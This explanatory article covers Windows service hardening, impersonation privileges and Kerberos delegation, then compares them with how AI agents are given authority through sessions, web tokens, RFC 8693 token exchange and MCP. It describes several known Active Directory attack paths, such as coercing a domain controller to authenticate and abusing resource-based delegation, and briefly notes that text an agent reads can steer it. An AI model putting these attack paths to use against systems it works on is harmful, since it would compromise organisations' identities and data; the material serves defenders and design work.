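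Forshaw asked Microsoft whether it would defend against an attacker who found a way to regain the privilege after a service had given it up. Microsoft said it would not defend this either if the attacker ended up as the same user with more privileges, because an account can't be protected from itself. Forshaw compared this to User Account Control, the Windows feature that asks administrators for confirmation before a program makes system-wide changes. *Windows Administrator Protection*, published in January 2026 by Google's security research team, Project Zero, says that Microsoft stopped treating that feature as a security boundary because the limited user and the administrator were really the same account with different groups and privileges. Two services that share the Local Service account are in much the same position.

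Microsoft does fix some attacks of this kind. In 2019 it issued a security update for a Windows service that ran as Local System but let any other service change its configuration, including which program it started. That attack did not involve impersonation, but Forshaw complained that Microsoft had also silently fixed several attacks that did, which made it hard to tell what the company was prepared to defend.

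A case in 2025 and 2026 tested the position again. *PhantomRPC*, published on Securelist by the security company Kaspersky, describes how privileged Windows programs regularly try to contact other services through RPC, including services that are switched off. A compromised service can take the place of the missing one and impersonate any program that connects. Windows did not reliably tell the real service from the impostor. In one attack, the client required the server to run under the Network Service account, but the compromised service ran under that same shared account and so passed the check. The attacks worked on fully updated Windows Server 2022 and Windows Server 2025.

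Kaspersky reported this to Microsoft in September 2025. Three weeks later Microsoft rated it as moderate because the attacker must already control a process with SeImpersonatePrivilege. It closed the case without planning an immediate fix. After Kaspersky published its research in April 2026, a Microsoft spokesperson told SecurityWeek that any update had to balance "existing compatibility and customer risk", and advised customers to apply least privilege. Microsoft's May 20, 2026 revision to its list of defended features concerned the protection of keys and credentials, and the list still does not include services.

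### Forshaw's experiment

Service hardening might still be useful if it stopped services from accessing each other's files and processes. Forshaw tested this in *Empirically Assessing Windows Service Hardening*, published on his blog, Tyranid's Lair, in January 2020. He hypothesized that a service without the impersonation privilege could not write to the resources of a service that had it, even if both ran under the same account. If it could write to them, an attacker might use the first service to take over the second, and then gain Local System access.

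Forshaw ran the experiment on a Windows 10 virtual machine with the December 2019 updates. He built a token for a service that did not exist, so no program could have granted it access on purpose. Anything the service could write to was open to it only because of the account it shared or a general permission. He listed the files, registry keys, processes, threads and other system objects that the account owned, and ran an access check on each one. He did this for both built-in service accounts, with an ordinary service token and with a write-restricted one. As a control, he used the token of the logged-on user, who should be able to write to nearly everything they own.

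| Account | Resources owned | Writable with ordinary token | Writable with write-restricted token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Service | 300 | 65.00% | 0.00% |
| Local Service | 574 | 62.89% | 0.70% |
| Logged-on user (control) | 13,171 | 99.83% | not applicable |

With an ordinary token, the unrelated service could write to 195 of the resources that Network Service owned and 361 of those that Local Service owned. With a write-restricted token, it could write to none of Network Service's resources and only four of Local Service's. Those four were events, small objects that programs use to signal each other, and their access lists let everyone write to them.

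Files and registry keys made up more than 95 per cent of the writable resources under each account because of how they get their access lists. When a service with its own SID creates something, the default list gives full access to Local System and that service. It also contains an "owner rights" entry, which stops the owner, normally the shared account, from changing the list as an owner usually can. But Windows uses the default list only if nothing else supplies one, and a new file usually inherits its list from its folder. The inherited list lacks the "owner rights" entry, so any service under the same account can act as the owner and grant itself access.

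Processes and threads were much better protected. The test found no writable threads and only one writable process, which belonged to the Windows audio service. Its developers seem to have replaced the default list with their own and left out the entry for owner rights. The audio process held SeImpersonatePrivilege, so a service under Local Service that had given up the privilege could regain it by taking control of that process.

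Forshaw concluded that ordinary service hardening provides no meaningful security boundary, but that hardening with write-restricted tokens is much more thorough. His figures support this contrast better than they support any exact level of risk. They come from a single run on one machine with no additional software, although he published his code so others could repeat the test. He also used write access as a proxy for the ability to take over a service. Some of the writable files may have been useless to an attacker, and his percentages count a forgotten settings file the same as the audio process. He did not trace each resource to the service that used it, and assumed that most belonged to services with the impersonation privilege. He left out one of the main channels Windows services use to communicate because his tools could not read its permissions by name.

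The test also did not cover reading or the Potato tools' attack. A service with a write-restricted token and SeImpersonatePrivilege might be unable to change any of its neighbours' files but still able to impersonate a Local System client that connected to it. Forshaw therefore said that a write-restricted service is effectively in a sandbox as long as it does not hold the impersonation privilege. Microsoft already defends the boundaries of some other sandboxes, and he saw no reason for it not to defend this one.

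### What administrators can do

Cocomazzi recommends three changes to a service's settings: a write-restricted token, an account that no other service shares, and a list of required privileges that omits SeImpersonatePrivilege. Since Windows 7, an administrator can give a service a virtual account, which belongs to that service alone and has no password to manage. This deals with the shared files and processes that Forshaw found. But virtual accounts and managed service accounts hold the impersonation privilege by default, so changing only the account leaves the Potato attacks possible.

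Removing the privilege blocks those attacks, though an attacker may regain it through another process. The engineer who defended impersonation still recommends dropping the privilege if the service doesn't need it. Even a "speed-bump" makes an attack more complex, and an attacker who doesn't know the system well may set off an alarm. Kaspersky gives similar advice and adds that administrators can monitor for privileged programs that try to contact missing services. In some cases they can turn on the real service, which makes it harder for an impostor to take its place.

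All of these settings are available in current versions of Windows, and each takes only a command or two, but it is hard to know what to put in them. Marcho says that finding out which privileges a service needs may take "trial and error", and warns administrators not to change them without thorough testing on an isolated system. Write-restricted tokens require even more work, because somebody has to find every place the service writes to and grant access to each. Microsoft's engineers called the feature expensive when they introduced it and asked their readers whether any tools existed to help, and only a few of the services in Vista used it.

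An administrator who gets the list of privileges a service needs wrong may break the service, perhaps weeks later, when it first tries something unusual. If nobody writes the list, nothing visibly goes wrong unless an attacker gets in. Pierini finds that organisations which carefully audit their access control lists often overlook privileges, and that the accounts of web servers, databases and backup programs frequently have more privileges than they need. A service's developers are better placed to write the list because they know what their code does, but Windows does not require them to.

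A file server that opens documents as Maria and Tom needs SeImpersonatePrivilege, so an administrator cannot remove it without changing how the server operates. A server that uses its own account for everything can run without the privilege. In the invented example, removing it would limit an attacker who took over that server to its 9,020 files, provided that no other process offered a way to get the privilege back.

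## Restricting where a borrowed identity can go

An administrator who lets a server impersonate its clients still has to decide where the server may use their identities. A file server needs Maria's identity only to open files on its own disk. The payroll site's web server needs it on another computer, which holds the salary database. To connect to that database as Maria, the web server needs proof that it is acting for her, and anyone who takes over the web server can use that proof too.

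Microsoft has introduced three designs for this, one each in Windows 2000, Windows Server 2003 and Windows Server 2012. All three rely on Kerberos, the protocol that Windows networks normally use for logins.

### Kerberos tickets

In Kerberos, users prove who they are with tickets, which are encrypted records that expire after several hours. A server called a domain controller issues the tickets. It also manages a domain, which is a group of user and computer accounts administered together, and stores the accounts' details in a directory called Active Directory.

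When Maria logs on, her computer obtains a ticket-granting ticket (TGT), which it can use to request other tickets without asking for her password again. By default, a TGT lasts 10 hours and the computer can renew it for up to seven days, according to Microsoft's *Using Protected Groups to Secure Privileged User Accounts*. Each time Maria uses a new service, her computer sends the TGT to the domain controller and gets back a service ticket for it. The domain controller encrypts the service ticket with a key based on the service's password, so a service with a different password cannot read it.

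Maria's ticket for the payroll web server therefore doesn't work at the database. Syfuhs (2021), in *Identity Delegation in Active Directory*, explains that this is a protection, because the domain controller has confirmed Maria's identity to the web server, but nobody has approved the web server to act for her anywhere else. Her TGT would let the web server get a ticket for the database, but also for every other service she uses.

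### Unconstrained delegation

In Windows 2000, Microsoft gave the web server a copy of the TGT anyway. An administrator first marks the web server's account as trusted for delegation. When Maria's computer connects to a server marked this way, it obtains a TGT that it can pass on and sends it with the service ticket. According to Microsoft's *1.3.3 Protocol Overview*, part of a technical specification, the web server then uses the TGT to request a ticket for the database in Maria's name. That ticket identifies the client as Maria, not the web server, so the database treats the request as hers. This is impersonation extended to another computer, though Microsoft calls it delegation.

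According to the specification, nothing limits what the web server does with the TGT next. It can request tickets for Maria's mail or any other service, and the domain controller will issue them. Brown, in *Exploring S4U Kerberos Extensions in Windows Server 2003*, writes that such a server could use its clients' credentials anywhere on the network "all day long". An attacker who takes over the server gets every user's TGT stored there. The server's local administrator can get them too, so a company that trusts someone to run one website is also trusting that person with its visitors' identities.

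Only an administrator with a special privilege on the domain controller can mark a server as trusted, and by default only the most senior administrators have that privilege. The database's owner has no say. Marking a server as trusted can also cover more than the administrator intended. Microsoft warned in its Windows 2000 documentation that trusting a computer's account extends to every service that runs as Local System on that computer, including any installed later.

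Brown thought that, because of these risks, very few organisations used the feature. However, in *Domain Controller Print Server + Unconstrained Kerberos Delegation = Pwned Active Directory Forest*, Metcalf (2018) reported finding it in about 75 per cent of the environments he and his colleagues reviewed. Those organisations were not a random sample, and some may have had only one server with the feature enabled, although one is enough for an attacker.

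### Constrained delegation

Microsoft acknowledges in *Windows Server 2003 Kerberos Extensions* that the older design was too risky for large organisations, because administrators could not exclude servers they did not trust. Under constrained delegation, the web server never receives Maria's TGT. Instead, a domain administrator lists, on the web server's account, the services where it may act for users.

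When Maria connects, the web server receives only her ordinary service ticket. It sends this ticket to the domain controller as evidence that she has connected, and requests a ticket for the database in her name. The domain controller checks that the service ticket is genuine and that the database is on the list. If the web server requests a ticket for Maria's mail, the domain controller refuses because mail is not on the list.

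The new ticket still names Maria as the client. It also lists the services that her identity has passed through, and the domain controller can write this list to its security log, as Microsoft's *S4U_DELEGATION_INFO and Constrained Delegation* explains. An investigator can therefore see that the web server was involved, even though the access checks on the database use Maria's identity.

Microsoft's specification states that the client, here Maria's computer, does not request constrained delegation and cannot control or detect it. Standard Kerberos already had a ticket limited to one further service, but the client had to request it. Brown concludes that under Microsoft's version, users have to trust the directory and its administrators. Microsoft's cloud service later adopted a similar exchange for web tokens. Syfuhs notes that this exchange can require the user's consent.

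The design also has to work for people who log on without Kerberos, for instance by typing a password into a web form, which leaves the web server with no ticket to use as evidence. Microsoft's solution, called protocol transition, lets the web server request a ticket to itself in Maria's name by giving only her username, then use that ticket as evidence. A domain administrator has to permit this with a separate flag on the web server's account.

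Joss (2025), in *Kerberos Deep Dive*, notes that the evidence was supposed to prove that the user was present, but with protocol transition the server creates the evidence itself. An attacker who controls the server can therefore act as almost any user on the listed services, even one who has never visited the site. Syfuhs calls this worse than unconstrained delegation and says that such a server needs the same security as a domain controller. This is true if the list includes something as important as a domain controller. If the list contains only a database of canteen menus, the attacker gains only the ability to change the menus under other people's names.

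The list is also less precise than it looks. *Another Word on Delegation*, from the security company SpecterOps, describes the researcher Alberto Solino's discovery that the part of a ticket naming the service isn't protected against changes. A thief can therefore turn a ticket for one service into a ticket for another on the same server. If the database server also shares files, permission to reach the database may be enough to reach the files.

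Windows has also had bugs in how it enforces the restrictions, including a flaw in validating these requests that Microsoft patched in November 2025. Silverfort's *You win some, you CheckSum* reports that an attacker who had stolen credentials and could intercept traffic between the machines could switch to a different user's identity and eventually take control of the whole domain. The list on the web server's account did not prevent this, because the attacker could use a permitted connection under another user's name.

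### Resource-based constrained delegation

The older designs store the permission to delegate with the front end, the server that users contact. Microsoft's *Kerberos constrained delegation overview* explains that the owner of the back end, such as the salary database, therefore had no way to know which front ends could act for users there, although each was a possible route for an attacker. Constrained delegation also worked only within a single domain.

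In Windows Server 2012, Microsoft moved the list to the back end, so the database's account now lists the front ends that may act for users on the database. The list is a security descriptor, the same structure that protects a file. According to ITPro Today's *How Windows Server 2012 Eases the Pain of Kerberos Constrained Delegation*, the domain controller runs an access check on the web server's identity against this descriptor before it issues the ticket. The owner of the database can add or remove a front end without asking a domain administrator, and the list can include front ends from other domains.

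Syfuhs thinks this makes more sense for security, because the database is what needs protecting. He compares it to a bank deciding for itself which armoured vans may enter its vault.

The web server still receives a ticket for one back end in Maria's name. But the flag that restricted protocol transition belongs to the front end's account, and the new design relies only on settings at the back end. The domain controller therefore always allows protocol transition, as if the flag were set, so any front end on the database's list can claim that Maria has connected.

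To compensate, Microsoft introduced two SIDs that record how a user's identity was established:

| SID | Meaning |
|---|---|
| S-1-18-1 | An authentication authority confirmed the identity after the client proved that it had the user's credentials |
| S-1-18-2 | A service asserted the identity |

The owner of a resource can put these identifiers in an ordinary access control list. For example, the owner of a folder of payslips could add an entry at the top that denies write access to S-1-18-2. If Maria reached the folder through the payroll site after logging on with Kerberos, she could change a payslip. If the web server had only asserted her identity, it could read the payslips in her name but not change them.

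This helps only if owners add such entries, and an attacker who controls the web server can still get around them by waiting for Maria to connect with Kerberos and using her real ticket as evidence. The domain controller copies the authorisation data from that ticket into the new one, so the request arrives with the SID for a proven identity. The SID is accurate because Maria did prove who she was, but she did not make the request.

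### Accounts that servers cannot borrow

Since Windows 2000, administrators have been able to exempt individual user accounts from Kerberos delegation with a setting called "Account is sensitive and cannot be delegated". If an administrator turns it on for Priya, her computer will not send her TGT to a server with unconstrained delegation, and the domain controller will refuse front ends' requests to act as her. The payroll web server can still identify Priya, but it cannot connect to the database under her name. If she needs the payroll site for her own work, she might have to use a second account.

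According to Microsoft's *Protected Users security group*, members of the Protected Users group cannot be delegated, and their TGTs expire after four hours and cannot be renewed. The group also blocks several older login methods. Microsoft advises administrators to test these restrictions before adding everyone in the most powerful groups, because they could lock themselves out.

Computers have accounts too, and a domain controller's account is among the most powerful in the domain. Microsoft says never to put computer accounts in Protected Users. The "sensitive" setting works for computers, but Silverfort's *Delegation Part Two* found that the usual administration tool shows the checkbox only for users. To protect a computer, an administrator has to know the setting exists and turn it on with a command. Silverfort, which sells identity security software, rarely sees sensitive computers with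 this protection.

### An example with 40 services

Suppose a company has 500 employees, none of them exempt from delegation, and each may use 40 services besides the payroll website. The website needs two of these, the salary database and an archive of payslips. Under constrained delegation, the domain administrator's list also includes a reporting database that the site stopped using years ago. Under resource-based delegation, the owner of the reporting database has noticed the old permission and removed it.

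Maria logs on at 9:00 on Monday and opens the payroll site at 10:00. By then an attacker has taken over the web server. Thirty employees, including Maria, connect before the security team finds out. The table shows what the attacker can reach. The "combinations" column is the number of employees the attacker can act as, multiplied by the number of services the attacker can reach as each one.

| Design | Services as Maria | Does Maria have to connect? | Combinations | How long access can last |
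|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 40 | Yes | 1,200 | Until her TGT expires: 10 hours, or seven days with renewal |
| Constrained, Kerberos only | 3 | Yes | 90 | Until the tickets expire, with similar limits |
| Constrained, with protocol transition | 3 | No | 1,500 | As long as the attacker controls the web server's account |
| Resource-based | 2 | No | 1,000 | As long as the attacker controls that account and the owners keep it on their lists |

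With unconstrained delegation, the attacker can copy Maria's TGT to another machine. If the security team cleans the web server at noon, the TGT still works until 19:00, or until 9:00 the following Monday if the attacker keeps renewing it. Disabling Maria's account may not end the access immediately either. Microsoft's *Maximum lifetime for user ticket* warns that service tickets issued before an administrator disables an account can keep working until they expire.

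Without protocol transition, constrained delegation works only with Kerberos and reduces the combinations from 1,200 under unconstrained delegation to 90. With protocol transition, they rise to 1,500 because the attacker can act as any of the 500 employees, not just the 30 who connected. The attacker can also keep requesting new tickets without waiting for anyone to log on. The resource-based design has the shortest list but still leaves 1,000 combinations.

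These counts give every service equal weight, which favours unconstrained delegation. Thirty people's mail may be worth far more to an attacker than 500 people's access to an old reporting database. The figures for the other designs may also be too low because of the weakness Solino found. If the servers behind the three listed services also ran four other services that Maria could use, the attacker might reach seven services as her instead of three.

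### Forcing a domain controller to connect

An attacker who controls a server with unconstrained delegation would most want a domain controller to connect to it. At a security conference in 2018, Lee Christensen, Will Schroeder and Matt Nelson presented a way to force that connection. The Windows print service lets any authenticated user ask a computer to send notices about print jobs to another computer. If a domain controller was running the print service, an attacker could have it send the notices to the compromised server. The domain controller then logged on to that server with its own account and sent its TGT. With that TGT, the attacker could copy the credentials of every account in the domain.

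Metcalf reports that Microsoft considered the print service's behaviour intentional and would not fix it. Administrators could turn the service off on domain controllers, which seldom need to print, but in *Not A Security Boundary* (2018) SpecterOps expected researchers to find other ways to force a computer to connect. Exempting the domain controllers' accounts should also have prevented the theft, but SpecterOps found that administrators almost never did this and usually exempted only domain administrators' accounts.

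The same attack worked between organisations. A forest is one or more domains that share a directory, and Microsoft had for years described it as a security boundary. Companies can set up a trust between their forests so that users in one can log on to services in the other. SpecterOps gives the example of a large company that buys a startup and connects their forests with a two-way trust. The startup has a forgotten test server with unconstrained delegation. An attacker who takes over that server can force one of the large company's domain controllers to connect to it, and so gain control of the large company's forest. Isolating the test server from the rest of the network adds steps to the attack but doesn't prevent it, because domain controllers have to be able to reach each other.

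SpecterOps reported this in October 2018. Microsoft replied within a week that it might change the behaviour in a future version but would not issue a security update, and it kept to that position in November. But in May and July 2019, Microsoft released updates that turned off unconstrained delegation across trusts by default. It warned that some applications would stop working.

Microsoft explained that the forest containing the service had been deciding whether to allow delegation, even though the credentials belonged to users in the other forest. An administrator can turn delegation back on, but that removes the boundary between the forests. SpecterOps' *Untrustworthy Trust Builders* (2025) describes the attack as still usable across trusts with delegation enabled. The 2019 change also applied only to trusts, so a server inside a single forest can still receive TGTs if an administrator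 has marked it as trusted for delegation.

### Who can edit the list

Editing a server's constrained delegation list requires the same special privilege as turning on unconstrained delegation. Microsoft added this restriction because attackers who could add a domain controller to the list of a server they controlled could take over the domain. Resource-based delegation does not require the privilege, because it was designed to let the back end's owners control delegation without a domain administrator. Anyone with permission to change one attribute of the back end's account can edit its list.

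In January 2019, the security consultant Elad Shamir published research on the consequences. A front end on a computer's list can act on that computer as almost any user, including an administrator, so someone who can edit the list can add an account they control and log on as an administrator. SpecterOps' *A Case Study in Wagging the Dog* (2019) explains that permission to change a computer's entry in the directory had become enough to take over the computer.

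The account the attacker adds must be a type that can run services. This is rarely an obstacle, because by default any ordinary domain user can create up to ten computer accounts, which qualify.

Shamir (2019) also reports in *Wagging the dog* that a computer can edit its own list. An attack based on this let a user with few rights gain full control of a Windows 10 computer, and it worked by default on every Windows 10 computer in a domain. The new design also weakened the older one, because an attacker who combined the two could use protocol transition from a server whose administrator had set it to Kerberos only.

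Microsoft declined to issue a security update and said it would improve its documentation instead. Its decision has some logic, because an account can edit the list only if somebody has given it permission to change the computer's entry. But many administrators had granted such permissions before resource-based delegation existed, when SpecterOps knew of no general way to use them to take over a computer. Microsoft then made those permissions more powerful by adding a new attribute, and the administrators had no reason to review them.

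Many people also have the permission by accident. Mollema traced one cause in *Abusing forgotten permissions on computer objects in Active Directory*. Active Directory groups related attributes into sets so that administrators can grant access to them together, and the delegation list belongs to a set called "User-Account-Restrictions". An administrator who creates an account for a new computer chooses who may connect that computer to the domain, and whoever is chosen gets write access to the whole set. Some administrators choose "Everyone" for convenience, and because the permission remains after the computer has joined, every user in the domain can then edit its delegation list. Active Directory does not log changes to the list by default.

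SpecterOps' *WriteAccountRestrictions (WAR)* (2025), by Garrett Foster, found the same permission on a larger scale. One client's service account for adding computers to the domain could edit the delegation list of every computer there, including some that had joined years before the account was created. An administrator had granted the permission at the top of the directory, and all the computers inherited it. Microsoft's guidance, updated that September, recommended this permission for such accounts.

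Attacks that use this permission are among the ten most common that SpecterOps finds at clients of its commercial product. At some clients, every user in the domain has the permission over the domain controllers. SpecterOps sells software that looks for these permissions, so its clients may not be typical. But it says administrators create the problem when they follow the official instructions, so carelessness isn't needed to explain it.

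The permission also covers the "sensitive" setting. If it extends to user accounts, its holder can remove Priya's exemption and then let a front end act as her. The holder still can't turn on unconstrained delegation, because Microsoft still requires the special privilege for that. But Foster showed a way around this too. Organisations often disable the accounts of retired servers instead of deleting them, and some of those servers had unconstrained delegation. Administrators often grant the right to enable accounts together with the right to reset their passwords. Someone with both rights can take over one of these old accounts, which the domain already trusts for unconstrained delegation.

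Foster recommends granting the permission over as few computers as possible and keeping retired accounts in a separate part of the directory that does not inherit it. Shamir advises organisations that don't use resource-based delegation to deny everyone the right to configure it. That may be most organisations, since Mollema had yet to hear from anyone who used it legitimately. But in 2019 Microsoft recommended resource-based delegation as the replacement for unconstrained delegation between forests.

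## How an AI agent is given authority

Suppose Maria asks an AI agent to write a monthly report from the salary spreadsheet. The agent has to open the file under somebody's identity, and there are four common ways to arrange this. The agent can run inside Maria's session, present a web token that identifies it as Maria, exchange her token for one that names them both, or log in under its own account.

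### Running in the user's session

Many coding agents run on people's own computers like any other program. When Maria starts one, its process gets a copy of her Windows token, so if the model's output calls for reading the spreadsheet, Windows runs the same check as if she had opened the file herself.

A log that records only the account will show Maria's. Process Monitor, the tool Turner used, also shows which program opened a file, so an investigator might recognise the agent. But agents often work by starting other programs. If this one uses an ordinary copying tool, the entry for the file will show that tool.

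The agent doesn't need SeImpersonatePrivilege, the Windows right that controls whether a thread may act with somebody else's token, because its process already runs as Maria. If an administrator removed the privilege from every account on her computer, some services would break, but the agent could still open every file on her disk that she can. If the spreadsheet is on a file server, the server needs the privilege to impersonate Maria when the agent's request arrives, so Windows checks whether the server holds it, not whether the agent does.

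Browser agents work similarly on websites. When an agent controls a browser in which Maria is logged in, its clicks go through her session, so the site checks her permissions and logs her name. South (2025), in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, warns that such agents bypass the controls that services place on their programming interfaces. A service can use scopes to limit a program that presents a web token, but the browser agent doesn't present one.

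A local agent may also have access to other accounts. Agents often reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting them to programs and data. The program that offers the tools is called an MCP server, even if it runs on Maria's own computer. Under MCP's *Authorization* (2026), a local server that exchanges text directly with the agent's program should take its credentials from its environment, the settings it receives when it starts. If those settings include a database password, the server logs in to the database using the account that password belongs to, which may not be Maria's.

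### Using the user's web token

If the spreadsheet is on an online document service, the agent needs a web token. In MCP's procedure, the agent first sends a request without a token. The service refuses the request and points the agent to an authorisation server, which issues tokens for that service. The agent opens this server's page in Maria's browser, where she logs in and approves the access. Her browser then returns a code to the agent, which exchanges it for a token and attaches the token to every later request.

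The document service checks that the token is valid, was issued for this service, and has scopes that cover the request. It generally checks Maria's own permissions too. The token names her as its subject, so the service treats each request as hers.

The token may also contain the identifier of the program that requested it. A log that includes this field can show which product a request came through, but not whether Maria typed the instruction or the model took it from a stranger's message.

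Some systems skip the approval and give the agent a token that Maria obtained for something else. Red Hat describes this as easy to build but dangerous, because an attacker who takes over the agent can do everything the token allows. If the token has a program identifier, it would name the program that first obtained the token rather than the agent. South reported that agents' actions often can't be distinguished from their users' actions, and called for tokens that identify the agent separately.

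### Exchanging it for a token that names both

*OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is an IETF standard that provides such tokens. In impersonation, one party has all of another's rights "within some defined rights context" and is indistinguishable from the other within that context. The context can be narrow, for instance a single service for one hour. In delegation, the acting party keeps its own identity, and everyone can see that it is acting for someone else.

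What Windows calls Kerberos "delegation" is what RFC 8693 calls impersonation, because the web server's ticket names the user, Maria, as the client. An engineer who reads that agents should use "delegation instead of impersonation" and turns on Kerberos delegation would get the opposite of what was advised. The term "named delegation" avoids this confusion by making clear that the service can see the agent's name.

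To get a token of this kind, the agent sends the authorisation server one token that represents Maria and another that represents itself. The server validates both and applies its own policy. It can also check whether Maria's token includes a field listing who may act for her. If the agent sends only Maria's token, the result can only be impersonation. Even if it sends both, the server decides whether the new token names both.

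For Maria's report, the main fields of the new token might look like this:

```json
{
  "sub": "maria",
  "act": { "sub": "report-agent" },
  "aud": "document-service",
  "scope": "files.read"
}
```

The subject field, "sub", identifies the person the agent is acting for. The actor field, "act", identifies the agent. The audience, "aud", is the only service that should accept the token. The scope limits what the holder may do there, in this case to reading files. A real token normally also includes an expiry time and the authorisation server that issued it.

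The document service can now check and log both identities. If the report agent passes some of the work to a second agent that draws charts, the authorisation server can issue a token that names the chart agent as the actor, with the report agent nested inside it as an earlier actor. Under RFC 8693, the service must ignore earlier actors when it decides on access, though it can log them. Earlier actors resemble the list of services that Windows stores in a constrained delegation ticket. But a Windows database decides access based on Maria's identity alone, while a service that follows RFC 8693 may also consider the current actor.

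The exchange does not cancel the token that represents Maria, so the agent may hold both tokens afterwards. In the standard's example of delegation, the user's original token is addressed only to the authorisation server, and other services should reject it. But if the report agent had started with a token for the document service, an attacker who took over the agent could use that token directly, and the agent's name would not appear. Cancelling the original token doesn't necessarily cancel the new one, because the standard creates no close link between them.

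### A name is not a limit

Adding the agent's name to a token does not by itself reduce what the token permits. In Jones and colleagues' example, the user's token has two scopes, "status" and "feed". The token issued in the exchange names the actor and still has both scopes. A service that checks only the subject and the scopes would allow the same requests as before.

The agent's name makes the log more useful. It also lets a service treat the agent differently from its user, but somebody has to write the rule for that. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, likewise distinguishes knowing which agent sent a request from establishing that the agent may carry out the requested action for the user.

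In a Red Hat demonstration, a separate program called a policy engine compares a user's permissions with an agent's and lets the agent open only documents that both may read, plus a public summary. One user, Bob, can open three of the five documents: a financial report, a set of administrative policies and the public summary. He delegates to an agent that its operators have allowed to read finance and engineering documents. Through this agent, Bob can open only the financial report and the public summary. The token supplies the names used in the comparison, but only the comparison reduces his access.

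Red Hat says its tokens follow RFC 8693, but its samples reverse the fields, making the agent the subject and the user the actor. If one agent passes work to another, the token lists the user as an earlier actor. Red Hat's policy engine considers every actor in the chain, but under the standard, services should ignore earlier ones. A service that followed the standard might therefore never check the user's permissions.

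An agent can also ask for fewer scopes when it exchanges a token, but a request that lists several services and several scopes covers every combination of them. Suppose the report agent needs to read from the document service and write to a report archive. If it requests one token for both services with both scopes, the request also covers writing to the document service and reading from the archive. The agent can avoid this by making a separate exchange for each service.

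### Logging in as itself

The agent can also have its own account. It presents its own credentials to the authorisation server and receives a token that names it as the subject and does not mention Maria. The document service then checks the agent's permissions and logs the agent's name. RFC 8693 treats this as neither impersonation nor delegation, because the agent is acting on its own behalf.

Under the MCP rules, an agent acting for a user should try to obtain a token with more scopes if a service refuses its request because the current token lacks one. This may mean asking the user again. An agent acting on its own behalf may do the same or give up.

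As with other service accounts, when an agent has its own account, the document service identifies and logs the agent as the requester, whether Maria or Tom asked for the salary spreadsheet. The software around the model therefore has to check who asked. Telling the model to refuse Tom is much weaker than an access check, because Tom's own messages may influence what the model does.

A single agent may act under different authority for different tools. *Whose Authority Reaches the Tools?* (Stevens, 2026), a consultancy's worked example on Google's cloud, describes an agent that uses an employee's authority for one query and its own identity for BigQuery, Google's data analysis service. A separate part of the system, rather than the agent, sends email after someone approves the message.

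### The nearest Windows mechanisms

Each arrangement has a rough counterpart in Windows.

| Arrangement | Nearest Windows mechanism | Where the match breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in the user's session | An ordinary program that the user starts | Text that the agent reads can change what it does next, in ways its programmers never planned |
| Uses the user's web token | Unconstrained Kerberos delegation | A forwarded TGT works for every service the user can reach, while a web token can be limited to one service and certain actions |
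| Exchanges it for a token naming both | Constrained Kerberos delegation | The database checks only the user, while an online service can check the agent too |
| Logs in as itself | A service account | An ordinary server has fixed code that decides what each client may do, while an agent's model may choose the action |

Token exchange and constrained delegation are the closest match. In both, a program that has received a request from Maria identifies itself to a central server, presents evidence of the request, and gets a credential for one further service. Windows requires an administrator to list the permitted services in advance. RFC 8693 leaves such rules to each organisation, so an authorisation server could apply an equally strict list or none.

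Which Windows credential the user's web token most resembles depends heavily on what the token allows. A token with broad scopes that many services accept is close to a forwarded TGT. One that only lets the agent read files at the document service gives an attacker far less, even though both tokens make the agent look like Maria.

### What the Model Context Protocol requires

MCP's rules affect a large share of agents. Programmers download its software development kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026). The current version, released on July 28, 2026, still makes authorisation optional, so an MCP server can conform to the standard without requiring a token.

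A remote server that does use authorisation should follow the OAuth procedure described above. The agent must state which MCP server it wants a token for, and the server must reject tokens issued for any other server. According to the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), the server must never pass the agent's token to another service. If the server needs data from the document service, it must use a separate token issued for that service.

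Kerberos service tickets have the same limit, and Windows servers use delegation to get a second ticket. MCP has no equally standard way to do this. In October 2025, South reported that MCP servers often relied on custom solutions to log in to the services behind them.

MCP's rules on scopes only partly follow least privilege. An MCP server should specify which scopes a request needs, and the agent should ask for only those. If the server doesn't specify any, the agent should request every scope on the server's published list, which is supposed to be short. When the agent later needs another scope, it requests a new token with the old scopes and the new one. For example, if the report agent started with permission to read files and needed to write a file once, its new token would allow both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of recent research, describes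 MCP's scopes as coarse-grained compared with research systems that tie authority to specific operations.

The Model Context Protocol (2026) project announced six changes to authorisation in May and made them in the July version. One requires agents to check which authorisation server a reply came from. Without that check, an attacker who runs one authorisation server might trick an agent into sending that server a code or token issued by another. The others include changes to how agents register and renew their tokens. None of the six requires a token to name the agent as a separate actor.

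An optional extension that also became stable in 2026 lets a company manage access to MCP servers through its identity provider, the system where employees log in, instead of having every employee approve every server. InfoQ's *AI Model Context Protocol Adds Centralised Auth for Enterprise* (2026) reports that the aim is for people to log in once and then use all the approved servers without further prompts. This moves the decision from Maria to an administrator, as constrained delegation did in Windows. She no longer has to approve requests she may not understand, but she also has fewer chances to notice what her agent can reach.

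The main rules of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) still assume that a person is there to approve access in a browser, as its maintainers acknowledge in their 2026 roadmap, last updated on November 16. An agent that runs overnight on a company's servers may have nobody to ask, and existing MCP servers often rely on pasted keys and long-lived credentials. The maintainers plan a standard way for agents to connect under their own identity or one that a user has delegated to them, including RFC 8693 token exchange. They also want to finish a method for making a program prove it holds a secret key when it uses a token, so that a thief who copies only the token cannot use it. They have moved the next version from December 2026 to March 30, 2027, and they describe the roadmap as current thinking, not a firm commitment.

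### The IETF drafts

RFC 8693 is a published standard, but the proposals for applying it and related standards to AI agents are still Internet-Drafts, which are working documents that expire after six months unless somebody updates them. Individuals can submit their own drafts, so a draft's existence is weak evidence that others support it. Adoption by an IETF working group is stronger evidence, though the group can still change or abandon the draft.

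*AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) is the most advanced of the proposals examined here. It describes how to apply OAuth and other existing standards to agents, and defines no new protocol. The IETF's WIMSE working group, which works on identifying programs across multiple systems, has adopted the draft and is continuing the work as draft-ietf-wimse-aims, although the IETF's page for the original draft lists it as expired.

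*OAuth 2.0 Extension* (Senarath, 2025) also proposes a way to handle consent: the request for access names a particular agent, so that the user explicitly approves that agent's actions. A later version (Thilina and Dissanayaka, 2025) expired in February 2026 before any working group had adopted it.

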